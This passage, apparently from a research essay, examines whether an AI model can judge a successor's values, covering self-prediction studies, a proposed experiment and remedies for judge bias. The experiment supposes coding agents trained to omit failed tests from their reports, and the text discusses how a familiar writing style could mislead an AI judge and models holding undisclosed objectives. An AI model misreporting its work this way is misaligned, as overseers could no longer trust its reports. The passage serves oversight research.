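The advantage did not extend to the behaviour most relevant to values. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Judging a successor's values usually involves long answers or many steps of action.

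Researchers disagree about why a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do. Binder and colleagues attribute this advantage to introspection, and suggest that a model may simulate its own answer internally. If so, an older model can't simulate a successor in the same way, because their parameters differ. Their second experiment supports this limit, since a model's self-knowledge seems to follow its current version. After they retrained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%.

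The rival explanation is similarity, which predicts that a predecessor would understand its successor better than an outsider does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities that they and other models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, and similar models also matched each other well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal processing better than other models did, even more capable ones, and that the more similar two models were, the better one could explain the other.

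These results don't settle whether models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model explains its own activations well simply because it already works with them, whereas another model first has to translate them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that models were no better at inferring their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at inferring another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position. It holds that models represent themselves better than other models do because they already have the relevant learned concepts, but that they need not be aware of how they process anything.

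A predecessor's advantage is useful mainly if it comes from similarity to its successor, but that similarity no longer holds where the successor has changed. If the two models make the same choice in 95% of situations, a predecessor that always predicts its own choice will be right 95% of the time. That high accuracy would hide the fact that it is wrong in every case where the successor has changed. Researchers could instead examine by hand the cases where the prediction and the successor's conduct differ, though Binder and colleagues point out that running a model is simpler than asking for a prediction. In Garg's experiment with stories, related judges were no better than others at recognising the author's character.

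### A test that crosses style with values

To find out whether style misleads a predecessor, researchers would need successors whose style and values vary separately. They could start with four copies of the predecessor and choose a priority that shows in actions more than in tone, such as a coding agent's honesty about failed tests. Two copies would keep admitting failures, and two would learn to leave them out of their reports. In each pair, one copy would keep the predecessor's writing style and the other would learn a new one. Before the predecessor reviewed the copies, the researchers would check the reports against the test logs to confirm the change in values, and measure the predecessor's perplexity on the copies' writing to confirm the change in style.

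The predecessor would then read records of each copy's work, without names, and decide whether the copy acts on the predecessor's values. The table gives invented pass rates for three possible outcomes.

| Successor | Only values matter | Only style matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, familiar style | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Same values, new style | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Changed values, familiar style | 20% | 90% | 50% |
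| Changed values, new style | 20% | 40% | 20% |

If only values affect the predecessor's approval, the worry is unfounded and approval is good evidence of continuity. We would also expect this result if judges favour relatives because they agree with them. If only style affects approval, it is no evidence about values. If both do, the gap between changed successors with familiar and unfamiliar styles, here 30 points, measures how much a familiar style raises approval of changed values. The 20-point gap between the unchanged successors measures the opposite error, where an unfamiliar style lowers approval of shared values.

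A predecessor may favor one style because it is clearer, not because it is familiar. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a second family and using each family's style as the other's new style. Clarity couldn't explain the result if each predecessor passed more models that wrote in its own family's style, but it probably could if both predecessors preferred the same style. This design also provides a standard for checking the predecessors' judgments, because the researchers set the values themselves and know which successors' values have changed.

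The number of records needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 50%, a study needs about 40 records for each kind of successor. For a rise from 20% to 26%, the effect implied by the CAREBench estimate, it needs about 700. A real study would also need several copies of each kind, since records from one copy all share its quirks.

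### Remedies that carry over

Withholding the author's name and swapping the order of the answers in comparisons work as well for judging values as for judging quality. A developer can also ask the judge about one value at a time, since Liao and colleagues found that judges overlook violations when they check a long list of rules.

Rewriting text in a neutral style is riskier here because a paraphrase may drop a caveat or soften a refusal, and those are part of the evidence about values. A safer approach would be to leave the record of actions untouched and have a model other than the judge rewrite only the prose around it.

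Using a judge from another model family removes the most direct way for a familiar style to affect the verdict, if the judge applies a written standard. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tested how well a model followed stated principles after GPT models had served as judges during its training. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.8 for the final evaluation because it came from a different family. It preferred the trained model's answers in 91.3% of comparisons, while a majority of human annotators preferred them in 85.3%, so an unrelated judge can still be more favourable than people are.

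An unrelated judge also has to be good at the task. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) chose GLM-5.1 partly because it was unrelated to the models under test, and took the majority of three verdicts with the answers in different positions. On small sets of pairs with known answers, it was right 70%, 60% and 65% of the time. The 60% was 12 of 20 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Panels of judges from several families may help, but they can't represent the predecessor's values any better than a single outsider can.

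*SAHOO* (2026) measures how far each successor in a series has changed from the initial model instead of from the previous version. Suppose a review flags any difference in conduct of more than 5 points on some scale, and each successor moves 3 points in the same direction. Comparing each successor with the previous version would never flag a difference, but comparing it with the original would flag the second successor, which has moved 6 points. Keeping the original as a fixed judge would also prevent the standard from drifting, but the judge would retain any bias it had towards the family's style.

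*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a way to learn about a model in detail without using a related model. Transluce, a research organisation, plans to train an oversight model on many varied experiments on the subject model. Given a question, such as whether the subject has an objective it wouldn't disclose, the oversight model would produce tests that people can check. The plan has no results yet. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, an outside model stopped improving well short of the subject's own accuracy, but it learned only from examples of simple behaviour, and Transluce plans to use much richer data.
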